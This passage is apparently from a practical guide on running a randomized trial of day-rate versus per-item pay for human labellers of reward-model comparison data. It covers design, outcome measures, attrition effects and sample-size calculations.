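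At the planet experiment's prices, $3,310 buys 100,000 cheaper labels or about 71,600 more expensive ones. Having fewer labels lowers √(log M) by only about 1.5%. If random mistakes act like a loss of labels, as the break-even formula implies, they also do little harm to a large project. The best reason for such a project to pay for more careful labeling would then be to prevent habits that annotators share, because their effect doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

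No such tolerance should be expected when labellers supply the correct answers to problems such as maths questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong answers in training on such problems, and measurably worse results when 20–30% of the answers were wrong.

### Setting up the trial

A buyer should randomly assign labellers, not items or weeks, to the two kinds of pay. All of them should first agree to work under either scheme. Otherwise fast workers may turn down the day rate, as they did in Herbst's experiment, and the groups will differ before the work begins. The buyer can also pair labellers with similar entry-test scores and toss a coin to decide which of the two gets the day rate. With this design, the buyer can learn how pay changes the work of people who would accept both schemes, but not who would apply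 for each.

Both groups should earn about the same per hour. In the earlier example, labellers on $160 a day took 90 seconds per comparison and completed 260 a day. Dividing $160 by 260 gives a per-item price of 61.5 cents, but labellers will probably speed up when paid per item. If they take 60 seconds, they will complete 390 in the same six and a half hours and earn $240 at that price. The buyer should run a short per-item pilot as well and base the price on the speed measured there. In this case, dividing $160 by 390 gives 41 cents.

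Each day-rate label then costs 50% more than a per-item one. If the per-item labels are 70% accurate, the day-rate labels break even at 74.5%, so it makes sense to design the trial to detect a rise to 75%. The buyer should keep pay fixed during the trial, since a raise or cut can itself change how carefully people work.

Everything else should be the same for both groups:

- **Items.** Each labeller gets a random list from one shared pool.
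- **Working conditions.** Hours, training, instructions and feedback are identical, and so are the rules for dismissal. A quota for the day-rate group alone would spoil the comparison.
- **Checks.** Hidden gold questions and repeated items appear equally often in both groups' lists. The gold questions should meet the criteria in the previous section.
- **Communication.** Each group has its own chat room, because labellers who compare earnings may change how they work.

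Gold questions cover only clear-cut cases, so reviewers should also judge a random sample of ordinary comparisons. They shouldn't know how the buyer paid the labeller or which answer the labeller chose. The buyer should hide submission times too, because a reviewer could guess the pay scheme from them. Two or three reviewers should judge each comparison independently, and the buyer can leave out any they disagree on.

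Boredom and learned shortcuts take time to show, so four weeks is a reasonable minimum, with the first week treated as practice. Standards can also drift over a long project. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a basic model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and checked whether labellers' preference between the two changed. A buyer can do the same to see whether one pay group drifts more than the other.

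### What to measure

The buyer should name one main outcome before the trial starts, and accuracy on gold questions is the most natural choice. Otherwise, the buyer could easily pick whichever of the six outcomes favoured the scheme they already liked.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gold questions, plus reviewers' choices on ordinary items | Gold questions that are too easy |
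| Self-consistency | Hidden repeats, at least a few days apart | A labeller who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent |
| Time | Median seconds per comparison, by difficulty | Idle time looks like reading |
| Cost | All pay, fees and checking, divided by usable labels | Leaving out paid training and breaks |
| Departures | Who left, when and why | Careless labellers may leave one group sooner |
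| Reward-model performance | Separate models trained on each group's labels | The usual accuracy test misses some damage |

A group's average accuracy can rise just because weaker labellers leave. Suppose half of a group is 80% accurate and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the weaker labellers leave, the average rises to 73.3%, though nobody has become more careful. The buyer should therefore include everyone's gold answers up to the day they left, keep each person in the group they started in and report how many left each group. It should also ask people why they are leaving, as Mao and colleagues did, because they may fear having their work rejected or feel that the price is unfair.

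Written explanations are a poor way to measure how carefully annotators work. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two answers and sometimes to explain their choice. On four of the 20 comparisons, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some wrote confident reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

The buyer should train reward models on each group's labels and compare them in two ways. Using the same number of labels from each group shows which labels are better, and using the labels each group produced for the same money shows which scheme is better value. To estimate how much of any difference is due to chance, the buyer can split each group into five random teams and train a model on each team's labels. If the five day-rate models differ from each other as much as from the per-item models, the difference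 between the schemes is weak evidence that one is better.

The effect on the reward models' accuracy will probably be small. Wu's models were 0.9 points less accurate with 10% of the labels reversed, and a trial is meant to detect a five-point difference in labels. Even with Wu's 8,552 test pairs, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. It would be more informative to have each reward model choose the best of, say, 16 new answers to the same prompts, and ask people who don't know which model chose which answer to compare the choices.

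### How many labellers

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

independent gold answers. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

A group of 25 labellers with 50 gold questions each would supply 1,250 answers, but they wouldn't be independent. A careless labeller is careless on many items, so 50 answers from one person reveal less about a pay scheme than one answer each from 50 people. The usual correction multiplies the number of answers by

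1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of gold questions per labeller and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers from the same labeller. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 4,310 answers from 86 labellers.

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that labellers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The buyer can estimate the correlation from the pilot. The table shows how many labellers each group needs.

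| Correlation | 20 gold questions each | 50 each | 200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86 | 50 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 122 | 86 | 68 |
| 0.10 | 181 | 148 | 131 |

Adding gold questions soon stops reducing the number of labellers needed. At a correlation of 0.05, each group needs at least 63 labellers, however many questions they answer. Stricter screening lowers this number by making labellers more alike, but the trial's result then applies only to people who pass the screening.

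Paying 172 labellers $160 a day for 20 days would cost about $550,000. Most of that would pay for labels the buyer needs anyway, but only a large project could run such a trial. A trial with ten labellers per group could reliably detect only a rise of about 14 points.

The trial can be smaller if the buyer measures every labeller's accuracy beforehand. For example, all labellers could answer 50 gold questions while on the same pay, and the buyer could then compare each person's later accuracy with the accuracy predicted from that score. About 41 labellers per group would be enough if people's accuracy is otherwise stable. The reduction in trial size will be smaller if some people respond to the change in pay much more than others.

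A small buyer can also have each labeller work under both schemes, in random order, with 50 gold questions under each. Differences between people then cancel out, and 24 labellers in total could be enough if pay affects them all similarly. But habits may carry over. Someone who learns to skim during two weeks of per-item pay may keep skimming on the day rate, which would hide part of the difference between the schemes. Leaving out data from the first few days after each switch reduces the problem but may not remove it.

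Even the full trial may not settle whether the day rate pays for itself. If it finds accuracies of 70% and 75%, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8.5 points, while the break-even gain in the example is 4.5. The buyer would have good evidence that the day rate improves labels, but not that it improves them enough to justify the cost. Showing that a true gain of five points exceeds 4.5 would take about 100 times as many labellers. With a result this close, the buyer should look at which mistakes each group made. If the per-item group chose the longer answer far more often on gold questions where the shorter one was correct, the day rate is the better buy even if its gain is slightly below break-even, because buying more per-item labels would only repeat the mistake.
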